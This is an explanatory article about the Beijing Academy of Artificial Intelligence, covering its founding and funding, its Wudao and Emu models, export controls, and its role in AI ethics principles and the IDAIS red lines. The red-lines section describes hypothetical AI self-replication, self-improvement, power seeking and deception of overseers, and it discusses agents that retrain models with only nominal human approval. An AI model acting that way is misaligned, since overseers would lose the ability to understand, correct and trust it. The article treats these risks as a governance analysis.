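# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI): founding, large models and safety research

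## How Beijing founded BAAI, and who funds and leads it

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute. Its Chinese name is 北京智源人工智能研究院, shortened in China to Zhiyuan (智源). The Beijing city government and one of its districts set it up in November 2018 with the backing of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Outside China, BAAI is best known for Wudao, a very large AI model it presented in 2021. It also published an early Chinese set of ethics principles for AI. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, so exports of US technology to it need a licence. People describe BAAI variously as a public research institute, a builder of large models and a safety organisation, and how well each description fits depends partly on who founded, funds and runs it.

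A neural network's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters or more, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In the Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, the word 安全 covers both safety (preventing serious harm from AI systems) and security (protecting the systems themselves against attack), and translators often cannot tell which one a Chinese speaker means. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an early English profile of BAAI from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gives both meanings when it says that BAAI's ethics centre would explore "safety or security principles".

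### The Zhiyuan Action Plan

In 2017 China's central government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set national goals for the industry and left much of the detail to ministries and local governments. The city of Beijing responded on 14 November 2018 by issuing the Zhiyuan Action Plan and opening BAAI. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) reports that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, attended the founding. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) said the new institute would build the plan's open AI service platform, with local universities and leading companies taking part.

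Xu Qiang, the head of the city's science and technology commission, gave the plan four tasks, which DigiChina set out:

- build an open AI ecosystem in Beijing, with open-source algorithms that draw on public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure;
- create a high-level joint laboratory to address basic ethical questions, run collaborative research and promote Chinese innovation;
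- identify, bring together and train elite researchers;
- make Beijing a global hub, through cooperation among companies, universities and institutes and through international summits.

No major public document accompanied the plan, and DigiChina pointed out that without stated goals it would be hard to tell whether the plan had worked. The plan's summits are the easiest part to check. BAAI's first international conference, in 2019, drew about 1,500 people. The eighth opened in June 2026, and by then the series had attracted more than 600,000 registrations and a dozen winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to 闫 (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*. Three years after BAAI's founding, Beijing Daily reported a firmer target for the institute itself, which was to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within its first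 decade, ending in 2028. The article did not name the ranking that would be used to judge this.

Accounts differ slightly on the ministry's role in the founding. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, names the city's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the district that contains Peking and Tsinghua universities, as founders. It lists the ministry only as a supporter. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, writes that the ministry helped form and fund BAAI. The two accounts are compatible if the city and district founded and directed the institute while the ministry gave official backing and some money. The amount of the ministry's funding is not public.

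Beijing wanted BAAI to be a single meeting place for the city's AI researchers. Its academic backers were Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its industry backers were Baidu (web search), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Megvii (image recognition), Meituan (food delivery) and Xiaomi (phones).

### Neither university, company nor ministry

BAAI is what China calls a "new-type research and development institution" (新型研发机构). Beijing had already created such institutes for brain research and quantum information. In a speech near BAAI's first anniversary, its director, Huang Tiejun, said that it was following rules the city had issued in 2018 for world-class institutions of this type, according to the news site Huanqiu. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*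 (2019) later described the category at the national level.

That document describes an independent legal entity with several kinds of investor, market-style management and flexible hiring. Its income can come from its funders, from government research grants and purchases, and from selling technology and advice. The funders sit on a board that chooses the director, approves the budget and annual plan, and can rewrite the articles of association. The director runs research and daily business and answers to the board. The visible parts of BAAI's structure match this description. Du found that BAAI's board in 2021 included senior scientists from Baidu, Megvii and Xiaomi, and that its advisers included the American computer scientists Michael I. Jordan and John Hopcroft.

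An institution of this type may register as a public institution, an enterprise or a "private non-enterprise unit", which is roughly a non-profit. LabIndex's *BAAI*, an entry in an online directory of AI laboratories, lists BAAI as a private non-enterprise unit, the first in China to focus on AI research. The word "private" is misleading because BAAI has had government funding and direction from the start, whereas such units normally operate without government funding, according to the translator of the ministry's document.

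Most Chinese universities are public institutions, which government departments create and lead. BAAI, by contrast, can recruit openly at market salaries and hire professors part-time under contract while they keep their university posts. A company laboratory serves owners who expect a return, but BAAI is a private non-enterprise unit, so it may not pay dividends to its funders and should put any surplus mainly into its own operations and research. Unlike a ministry, it cannot issue binding regulations.

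The state still has ways to control BAAI. Under the ministry's document, new-type institutions are to choose their own research topics, but each should have a Communist Party organisation inside it to ensure the Party's leadership. The document also allows local governments to tie their support to performance reviews, and allows whoever establishes an institution to dissolve it. On paper, then, BAAI's managers have a good deal of freedom in how they work, but the city can dissolve the academy.

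### Money

BAAI's annual budget is not public. The nearest official document is the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's departmental budget for 2026, *北京市科学技术委员会2026年度部门预算信息公开*. It describes the commission as responsible for setting up, managing and serving new-type institutions. The budget totals 10.34 billion yuan, up almost 9 per cent on the year before, an increase the document attributes partly to greater support for these institutions. It gives no amount for BAAI and does not list it among the commission's 19 subordinate budget units.

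LabIndex estimates BAAI's budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan a year (420 to 700 million US dollars) but gives no source. That would be 29 to 48 per cent of the commission's planned spending for 2026, which also has to cover the city's natural science fund, its other institutes and many technology projects. Haidian, the ministry, partner companies and research contracts could in principle make up the difference, so the estimate is not impossible, but it is too weak to rely on. The ministry's 2019 document encourages new-type institutions to publish annual reports but does not require them to.

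### The Zhiyuan Scholars

One part of BAAI's spending with published figures is the Zhiyuan Scholars scheme, launched in April 2019, which pays leading AI researchers to work on problems they choose. Huanqiu listed four grades: chief scientists, research project managers, researchers and young scientists. BAAI planned to support 100 people a year until 2021, or 300 in all. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) put the stipend at more than 500,000 yuan each a year, then about 74,800 US dollars. With all 300 scholars on the scheme, the stipends alone would have cost at least 150 million yuan a year. Scholars also received research money and data.

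Recruitment ran well behind the plan. By January 2020 BAAI had named 65 scholars, 47 of them established and 18 rising, and only four worked in the private sector. In late 2021, when the three years were nearly up, Beijing Daily counted 94. Some earlier scholars may have left by then, so the total ever appointed could be higher, but 94 is far short of the planned 300. LabIndex says the scheme supports about 300 researchers, but that figure appears to be the target rather than the number appointed.

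According to DigiChina, Huang said that BAAI's scholars may pursue any AI project they like except those on a "non-public negative list". These terms are generous for research funding, since most grants tie the recipient to a project that the funder has approved in advance. But outsiders cannot read the list. It might exclude only weapons work or subjects that another Beijing institute already covers, or it might exclude research that would embarrass the government or a partner company. If BAAI's scholars publish nothing on a subject, outsiders cannot tell whether they lacked interest or permission.

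BAAI's scholars work there part-time and hold posts elsewhere, so the list limits what they can do with BAAI's money but not necessarily what they can study. It probably never affects most work on algorithms. It matters much more for any claim that BAAI can act as an independent critic of AI, because a funder would be most tempted to restrict that kind of work, and the restrictions are secret.

### From paying researchers to employing them

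The scholars scheme also raised a question about what BAAI itself contributed. In November 2019 Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, offered what he called a "cynical take" that BAAI's technical contribution was mostly public relations for the benefit of officials. He made an exception for its work on ethics and safety. Huang had presented Objects365, a large collection of labelled images for training object-recognition systems, as an achievement of the institute. Ding noticed that the paper behind it came from Megvii, whose chief scientist had supervised the work, and listed BAAI as one of three sources of support. He had similar doubts about the ten joint laboratories that BAAI planned with industry, because a company such as Megvii could simply have gone to Tsinghua.

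The criticism was fair when BAAI was a year old and mainly distributed money and convened people, but it fits less well two years later. In June 2021 Du said the institute had about a hundred researchers of all ranks. Late that year Beijing Daily reported more than 260 people, made up of the 94 part-time scholars and a full-time research and engineering team of more than 160. By then BAAI had its own engineers, which it needed to build large models. The same article credits BAAI with having "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in three years, but Ding's question still applies, since professors on BAAI stipends could have written many of them anyway. No public breakdown of the staff covers the years since.

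### The leaders

Three people have held the top posts. English-language sources translate the title 院长 as dean, principal, president or director. "Director" is the clearest, because the holder runs the institute day to day while a chairman heads the board.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman, led the project that produced BAAI. He earned a doctorate in Denmark in 1991, became known for his work on computer analysis of images and video, and in 1998 helped found Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory. According to LabIndex's *Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江)*, he ran the Chinese software company Kingsoft from 2011 to 2016 and then joined the investment firm Source Code Capital as a venture partner. He was still a partner there in 2021, while he chaired BAAI.

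Huang Tiejun was the first director. He came from Peking University, where he headed the computer science department, and by 2021 he was also vice-chairman of BAAI's board. He gave up the directorship in early 2024 and became chairman. LabIndex lists Huang as chairman of the board but also still lists Zhang as "Founder & Chairman", and it gives no date for the change.

Wang Zhongyuan has been director since February 2024. He studied at Renmin University in Beijing and started his career at Microsoft Research Asia. According to LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, he then worked at Facebook, at Meituan, where he built a very large database of restaurants and entertainment, and at the short-video company Kuaishou, where he was a technical vice-president. China's premier, Li Qiang, visited the institute a month after Wang's appointment, as Jiang noted in the *South China Morning Post*. Wang was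 still director when BAAI opened its annual conference on 12 June 2026, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026). Wang, a manager from the technology industry, replaced a professor, though BAAI's leadership had included someone from industry, Zhang, from the beginning.

Zhu Songchun's place on BAAI's 2021 board regularly causes confusion because he also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a separate state-backed body created in late 2020. According to CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, BIGAI's sole mission is to develop software that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

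Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) summarises an interview in which Huang said BAAI's task was to make original breakthroughs by taking on work that universities cannot do and companies are "reluctant to do". He called the AI companies that have grown out of the institute a by-product. BAAI's legal form and public funding do not establish that it has succeeded at this task. Large models are a good test of whether it can do what universities cannot, because training them takes more computing power and more engineers than a university department usually has. AI safety research is a better test of whether it does work that companies are reluctant to do, because much of that research earns nothing and may slow a product down.

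## The models: from Wudao to Emu, and the software around them

BAAI began work on Wudao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the way") in October 2020, a few months after the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that wrote far more fluently than its predecessors. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the team.

### Wudao and its 1.75 trillion parameters

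BAAI announced Wudao 1.0, a family of four models, on 11 January 2021. Wen Yuan (2.6 billion parameters) handled Chinese language tasks, Wen Lan (1 billion) captioned images, Wen Hui (11.3 billion) generated poems and images, and Wen Su predicted protein structures. Even Wen Hui had only about a fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-3.

Wudao 2.0 followed on 31 May 2021 (some reference works wrongly say 2022). It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of the previous record holder, Google's Switch Transformer. BAAI trained it on 4.9 terabytes of images and text, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of raw web text and kept only about 0.57 terabytes after filtering. Wudao's text collection was therefore probably larger, although writers often compare its 4.9 terabytes with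 GPT-3's unfiltered 45.

The parameter counts are harder to compare. GPT-3 is a "dense" network, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token (a unit, such as a piece of a word, into which software cuts data before a model processes it). Wudao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. In early 2021 the only system that could train such models at scale depended on Google's own chips and software. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, described the open-source alternative that Tang's team built for ordinary graphics chips (GPUs). One layer of the network works like this:

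1. The layer holds a pool of experts. Each is a small neural network, and all of them accept the same kind of input and produce the same kind of output.
2. Another small network, the gate, gives every expert a score for the token at hand.
3. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores, typically two.
4. It multiplies each of their outputs by that expert's score and adds up the results.

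The output for a token x is y = Σ sᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ is an expert, sᵢ is its score, and the sum covers only the selected experts. Because the scores are part of the output, training improves the gate along with the experts.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose one has 20 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 98 experts of 10 billion each, for a total of 1 trillion. If the gate selects two experts per token, each token uses 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 billion parameters. A dense model with 100 billion parameters uses all of them for every token, so the first model has ten times as many parameters but does less than half as much arithmetic per token. Wudao, with 1.75 trillion parameters, is a mixture-of-experts model, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, is dense. The tenfold gap therefore does not mean that Wudao was ten times as capable or took ten times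 as much computing to train.

The idle parameters still have some value. He and colleagues trained two versions of a 12-layer language model on eight GPUs for 70 hours each. One was dense, and the other had 96 half-sized experts in each layer and used two per token, so it did almost the same amount of arithmetic with 48 times as many parameters in those parts of the network. The dense version completed training steps about three times as fast because it did not have to send tokens between chips, but the mixture of experts made smaller prediction errors after the same number of hours.

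That was a small experiment, and it is the only complete training run in the FastMoE paper. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), from a Microsoft team with a competing system, noted eight months after Wudao 2.0 launched that FastMoE results for large-scale training "are not available yet". BAAI publicly showed Wudao 2.0 writing essays, poems and traditional couplets, captioning pictures, producing images from descriptions and powering a virtual character. But it did not release the full model's weights, so outsiders could not run their own tests on it. Wudao 2.0 is good evidence that BAAI could assemble the people and computers for a very large training run, but the quality of the resulting model is much less certain.

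### The people and companies

Three of FastMoE's six developers became important figures in China's AI industry. Tang had already co-founded Zhipu, a spin-off from his Tsinghua laboratory, in 2019. Zeng Aohan later worked on Zhipu's GLM models, which continue a design that Tang's group developed during the Wudao project. Yang Zhilin, who was then also at the start-up Recurrent AI, founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, in 2023. Another Wudao researcher, the Tsinghua professor Liu Zhiyuan, worked on the Wen Yuan language models and co-founded ModelBest in 2022.

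BAAI deserves only part of the credit. Zhipu is older than Wudao, and most of these people were Tsinghua staff or students who would probably have worked on language models anyway. BAAI gave them a shared project larger than a university laboratory could usually afford, at a time when few Chinese companies were attempting anything similar.

### Plagiarism in a survey

Wudao also gave BAAI the standing to lead *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey of large models with about 100 authors. It set out to cover their training data, computing systems, key techniques and uses. In April 2022 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, showed that the survey contained passages copied from several other papers, including one of his own on removing duplicated text from training data.

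BAAI confirmed the copying and apologised the same month. It said that the survey consisted of 16 separate articles, each with its own authors, and that it would remove the copied passages and ask outside experts to investigate. The authors later withdrew the survey. The case suggests that BAAI had put its name to more writing than it could check, a known risk for an institute that works through part-time scholars at many universities. It has no bearing on whether BAAI's models worked.

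### Emu: one method for text, images and video

By 2023 several Chinese companies were training their own language models. BAAI released an open series called Aquila that year, but its most distinctive work moved to multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data. Huang Tiejun explained why in a 2026 interview, available in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Language models learn by predicting the next token. Huang believes the same method can work for every kind of data, and that BAAI should test the idea while it is still "more of a belief than a proven solution".

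Most image generators use a different method, diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step until a picture appears. Systems that answer questions about pictures usually attach a separate image-recognition network to a language model. *Emu3* (2024) describes an attempt to avoid both diffusion and the separate network. Pictures have no words to predict, so BAAI first had to turn them into tokens.

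A separate network called a tokenizer does this. It shrinks an image by a factor of eight in each direction, so a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells. It then replaces each cell with the closest match from a fixed "codebook" of 32,768 visual patterns. The number of that pattern is the token, and the picture becomes a sequence of 4,096 tokens. For video, the tokenizer also compresses four frames into one such grid. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels, with some loss of detail. Each token takes 15 bits to store (2¹⁵ = 32,768), so the sequence is about a hundredth of the size of the uncompressed picture.

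Emu3 then learns from documents that mix text tokens and visual tokens, and its only task is to predict the next one. Training minimises

L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The weight wₜ is 1 for text and 0.5 for visual tokens, which would otherwise dominate because there are so many of them. The order of the document determines what the model learns. If a caption comes before its picture, predicting the next token means drawing what the caption describes. BAAI moved the caption behind the picture in some of the documents, and there the same task means describing an image.

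Emu3 has 8 billion parameters. In September 2024 BAAI reported these results:

- **Making images.** People judged pictures made from 100 prompts. Emu3 scored higher than SDXL, a leading open diffusion model, and about level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3.
- **Making video.** On VBench, a standard test, Emu3 scored 80.96. The open model OpenSora 1.2 scored 79.76, while two commercial systems, Kling and Gen-3, scored 81.85 and 82.32.
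- **Understanding images.** Emu3 beat LLaVA-1.6, an open model of similar size, on average across twelve tests. It did much better at reading text in pictures but worse on several tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

These results are respectable for a new method, though most of the comparisons were with open models that were not the strongest of their time. The unification was also incomplete, because after the shared training BAAI fine-tuned Emu3 separately for generating images and for answering questions about them. Users therefore got specialised versions of one model.

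BAAI launched Emu3 on 21 October 2024. CGTN (2024), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, called it a "multimodal world model", and Jiang said BAAI was among the first in China to release a multimodal model. *Nature* published the research in February 2026. By then BAAI had also adapted Emu3 to control robots by treating their movements as tokens. According to Huang, the adapted model did as well as specialised systems on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm carries out long sequences of instructions.

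### Emu3.5 and the return of diffusion

*Emu3.5*, released in October 2025, applied the same objective to much more data. Over half of its training data came from 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage. BAAI took a still frame roughly every four seconds and placed the transcribed speech between the frames. A model that predicts the next token in such a sequence has to learn how scenes change over time and how people explain what they are doing.

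| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2024 | October 2025 |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34.1 billion |
| Starting point | trained from scratch | Alibaba's Qwen3 language model |
| Visual patterns in the codebook | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Tokens for a 512 × 512 image | 4,096 | 1,024 |

Emu3.5's main rival was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana. On ImgEdit, a test of editing images from instructions, Emu3.5 scored 4.41 and Google's model 4.28. On a test of rendering long text in images, Emu3.5 ranked first in English and second in Chinese, behind Alibaba's Qwen-Image. BAAI also compared illustrated stories, step-by-step guides and plans for a robot's actions. Emu3.5 won 49.2 per cent of the story comparisons and lost 40.5 per cent. In robot planning, it won 67.1 per cent and lost 30.5 per cent.

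BAAI ran all these comparisons itself, and AI models did much of the judging. GPT-4.1 scored the editing test, and ChatGPT picked the winning stories and guides. Small leads such as 4.41 against 4.28 are therefore weak evidence of which model people would prefer. But Emu3.5 has open weights, so other researchers can repeat the tests, which was never possible with Wudao 2.0. BAAI's *Emu3.5* model page also offers web and mobile apps.

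Huang calls next-token prediction the only universal route to general AI and considers diffusion suitable mainly for the narrow job of making images. Emu3.5 still learns by next-token prediction, but it fits that view less neatly than Emu3 did because BAAI went back to diffusion for speed and for video. A large picture takes about 4,000 tokens, and producing them one at a time is slow. BAAI therefore added a stage that uses a form of diffusion. The model starts with noise in place of all of a picture's tokens and refines them together in several steps, which makes image generation about 20 times faster. The decoder that turns Emu3.5's key frames into smooth video is also a diffusion model, which BAAI built from Alibaba's Wan2.2.

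BAAI's purpose is to do research that companies will not, yet it built Emu3.5 from an Alibaba language model and used another Alibaba model to generate many of the descriptions of its training images. Using open weights is normal and saves a great deal of money, but it meant that BAAI was no longer building its largest models entirely on its own, as it had tried to do with Wudao.

### Wujie and the 2026 world model

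In June 2025 BAAI grouped its newer models under the name Wujie (悟界), which replaces the "way" in Wudao with a word for a realm or boundary. According to 闫, they include a multimodal world model, a model for brain science and an "embodied brain" for robots. A world model predicts how an environment will change, for example whether a cup will break if a robot drops it.

BAAI presented a new world model, Physis-v0.1, at its conference on 12 June 2026. CGTN (2026) reported that BAAI called it the world's first general world foundation model. Wang Zhongyuan said that robots still struggle to judge whether an object is fragile or to notice hazards that people see at once. The announcement is hard to assess because CGTN's report gives no parameter count, training data or test results. The claim to be first is also questionable, since BAAI had already called Emu3 and Emu3.5 world models, and the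 American chipmaker Nvidia had been offering "world foundation models" under the name Cosmos since January 2025.

### BGE and FlagOS

BGE, short for BAAI General Embedding, is much less spectacular but among BAAI's most useful products. It is a series of open embedding models that BAAI began releasing in 2023. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program can then match "how do I get my money back" with a page headed "refund policy", although the two share no words. Many chatbots use such models to find documents before they answer. BGE-M3, released in 2024, covers more than 100 languages. It has well under a billion parameters, too few to count as a large model, and is cheap to run. The BGE series probably has more regular users among software developers than Wudao or Emu.

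FlagOS is a collection of open-source software meant to let developers write an AI model once and run it on chips from several makers. Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a laboratory that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite a good deal of code. Tang's team, for example, wrote parts of FastMoE in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own chips, to make it fast. FlagOS sits between models and the hardware. It includes a compiler that translates programs into instructions for a particular chip, a library of common calculations, and FlagScale, which divides training among many machines.

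BAAI used FlagScale to train and run Emu3.5, so at least that part of the software has handled a large project. ITBear's *2026北京智源大会启幕* (2026) reported that version 2.1 of FlagOS came out at the June 2026 conference. This kind of work suits a public institute because the benefits of a common layer are spread over the whole industry. A chipmaker has good reason to improve software for its own chips, but little to make it easy for customers to leave.

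### The US Entity List

Chinese laboratories need such software partly because of American export controls. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department applied these controls directly to BAAI by adding it to the Entity List, along with dozens of other organisations, most of them Chinese. The department said BAAI had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. It did not publish its evidence, which is usual for these listings. The department had added Zhipu to the list two months earlier.

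BAAI objected that the decision had no factual basis and asked the department to withdraw it, stressing that it was a non-profit research institution. China's foreign ministry condemned the listings as an abuse of national security arguments. A non-profit institute can still do military work, though, and anyone, including an army, can download the models BAAI publishes openly. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the department had found specific defence projects or was mainly worried about what BAAI's general research could make possible.

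The licence requirement also covers shipments from third countries, and officials usually refuse applications. The listing had less effect on access to the most powerful AI chips, because the United States had restricted their sale to all of China since October 2022. It affects ordinary purchases more, such as less advanced chips, servers and commercial software that other Chinese buyers can still get. BAAI released Emu3.5 seven months after the listing, so it could still train a model of that size, perhaps on equipment it already owned. A new attempt at Wudao's scale would depend much more on Chinese chips and on how well FlagOS works with them.

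The rules do not cover published research or open-source software. American scientists may read BAAI's papers, download its models and write papers with its staff, as long as they do not hand over unpublished technology that needs a licence. Some universities and companies avoid listed organisations to be safe, so the listing can discourage legal work. Some contact between scientists has continued. At BAAI's conference in June 2026, the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie discussed AI and security with one of the institute's researchers, and Andrew Barto, an American pioneer of machine learning, spoke by video link.

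## Ethics principles, red lines and international dialogue

BAAI invited foreigners to discuss the risks of AI more than a year before it began work on Wudao. It published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five "red lines" for AI.

BAAI has written AI principles and co-hosted the drafting of red lines, but it has no power to make binding rules. A statement of principles lists values, such as fairness, that developers and users should aim for, but they decide how far to go. A red line is a kind of AI behaviour or use that should never be permitted, so outsiders can in theory check whether a system has crossed it. A binding rule comes from an authority that can punish people for breaking it. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, regulators can order a company to suspend a service.

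### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* are dated 25 May 2019. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) gives the release date as 28 May, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) had already appeared on 26 May. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who ran BAAI's Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety, led the drafting. Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text on the day of release. TechNode also names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers.

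The 15 principles fall into three groups:

- **Research and development (seven).** Developers should do good, serve humanity, act responsibly, control risks, design ethically, include people whom AI might otherwise neglect, and share the benefits through open platforms.
- **Use (three).** Users should know enough to avoid misuse, the people an AI system affects should give informed consent, and they should receive training to help them adapt.
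- **Governance (five).** Policymakers should be cautious about uses that threaten many jobs, cooperate across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race", revise the rules as AI develops, write detailed guidelines for particular fields, and plan for the long term.

"Control Risks" and "Long-term Planning" are the principles most relevant to extreme risks. Under "Control Risks", developers should make "continuous efforts" to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. The aim is to secure the data, protect the system and keep its surroundings safe, so the principle covers both safety and security, the two meanings of 安全.

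Under "Long-term Planning", the drafters encouraged researchers to keep studying the possible dangers of "Augmented Intelligence", artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. The drafters also suggested considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. TechNode thought BAAI's text had more substance than the principles issued a few days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because it mentioned AGI and superintelligence.

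Neither principle commits anyone to much. A company that makes one small improvement a year could say it was making continuous efforts, and almost anyone can claim to encourage research. The document sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to check compliance. TechNode believed the drafters were sincere but found the text hard to take seriously given China's mass surveillance. In the month of the release, Alibaba brought a city-management system with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras to Shanghai. The principles call for informed consent and respect for privacy, but endorsing them did not oblige Alibaba to change anything.

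DigiChina was more hopeful in 2020, calling the principles "still vague" but arguing that they could guide later regulation because BAAI brought together the officials, academics and companies who would have to work out the details. Some of the ideas had already appeared at the national level in June 2019, when a government expert committee, on which Zeng has served, issued its own governance principles. In DigiChina's *Translation*, these include "open collaboration" across disciplines and borders and "agile governance", both close to items on BAAI's list. The similarity is weak evidence that one document shaped the other, because they came out only about three weeks apart and their drafters could draw on many of the same foreign examples.

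A better case for influence comes from *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The committee made preventing loss of control a principle and warned that AI might develop faster than people can predict or manage. BAAI had included such long-term risks in a Chinese document seven years earlier, but by 2026 many others had raised them too, and the framework is guidance rather than law. BAAI's principles probably helped make the subject respectable in China, but there is no clear sign that any binding rule took its content from them.

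### Where Zeng Yi's work went

Zeng continued this work, but mostly outside BAAI. A later paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, on red lines against threats to human existence, lists his affiliations as the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which he founded, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A joint statement from AIR Net (2025), a new international research network, described him as director of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, which is separate from BAAI and dates from September 2024. It is unclear whether BAAI closed its own ethics centre or merged it into another team.

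### The five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. Four people convened the first, near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

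The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research group FAR.AI, hosted it in partnership with BAAI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 24 signatories to the resulting statement in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. They included Zeng and three people who held posts at BAAI: Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman; Huang Tiejun, the chairman; and Wang Zhongyuan, the director.

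IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five lines:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Without "explicit human approval and assistance", no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself. The line also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
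3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

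Unlike the red line on power seeking, which concerns a system's actions, the one on cyberattacks concerns its abilities. A model that could cause serious damage by hacking on its own would cross that line even if it never left the laboratory. Developers can test for such an ability before it does any harm. But "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" have no agreed thresholds, so the signatories wanted researchers to make the lines measurable before any system came close to crossing them.

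They also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. An international audit would decide whether each country's rules met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross a red line. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

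Most of this requires governments to act, but the statement does not bind them. Concordia AI pointed out that the head of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research had both signed without committing their companies to any specific measure. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials in a private meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", which is encouraging, although this comes from the organisers' own account, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

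### When does assisted coding become self-improvement?

The red line on self-improvement is easy to apply in simple cases. If a programmer asks a model for faster training code, reads and tests the answer, and uses it to train the model's successor, this does not cross the line, because a person approved the change and did much of the work. BAAI's use of an Alibaba model to describe training images for Emu3.5 is also acceptable, since BAAI's staff directed the project.

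Suppose a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) makes 400 changes to the training code overnight and trains a better model. In the morning an engineer reads a one-page summary and clicks "approve". The engineer has given explicit approval, but only of a summary, and the only assistance was one click. A lenient reader of the statement could say that a human had the final word, while a strict reader could reply that the new model already existed by then and nobody understood how it was made.

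The strict reading seems closer to what the signatories wanted, since approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand what they are approving. A workable test would be whether someone who understood the changes had a real chance to reject them before training began. The statement contains no such test, so two laboratories could work in the same way and disagree about whether they had crossed the line. In 2026, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to produce the next.

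### Signatures after Beijing

BAAI was most involved in the dialogues in Beijing and less involved after that. The web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists who signed the early statements, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* has the full list for Shanghai.

| Dialogue | Date | Main subject | Signatories from BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
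| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance | Zhang |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines | Zhang, Huang, Wang |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Zhang, Wang |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | None |
| London | April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unclear |

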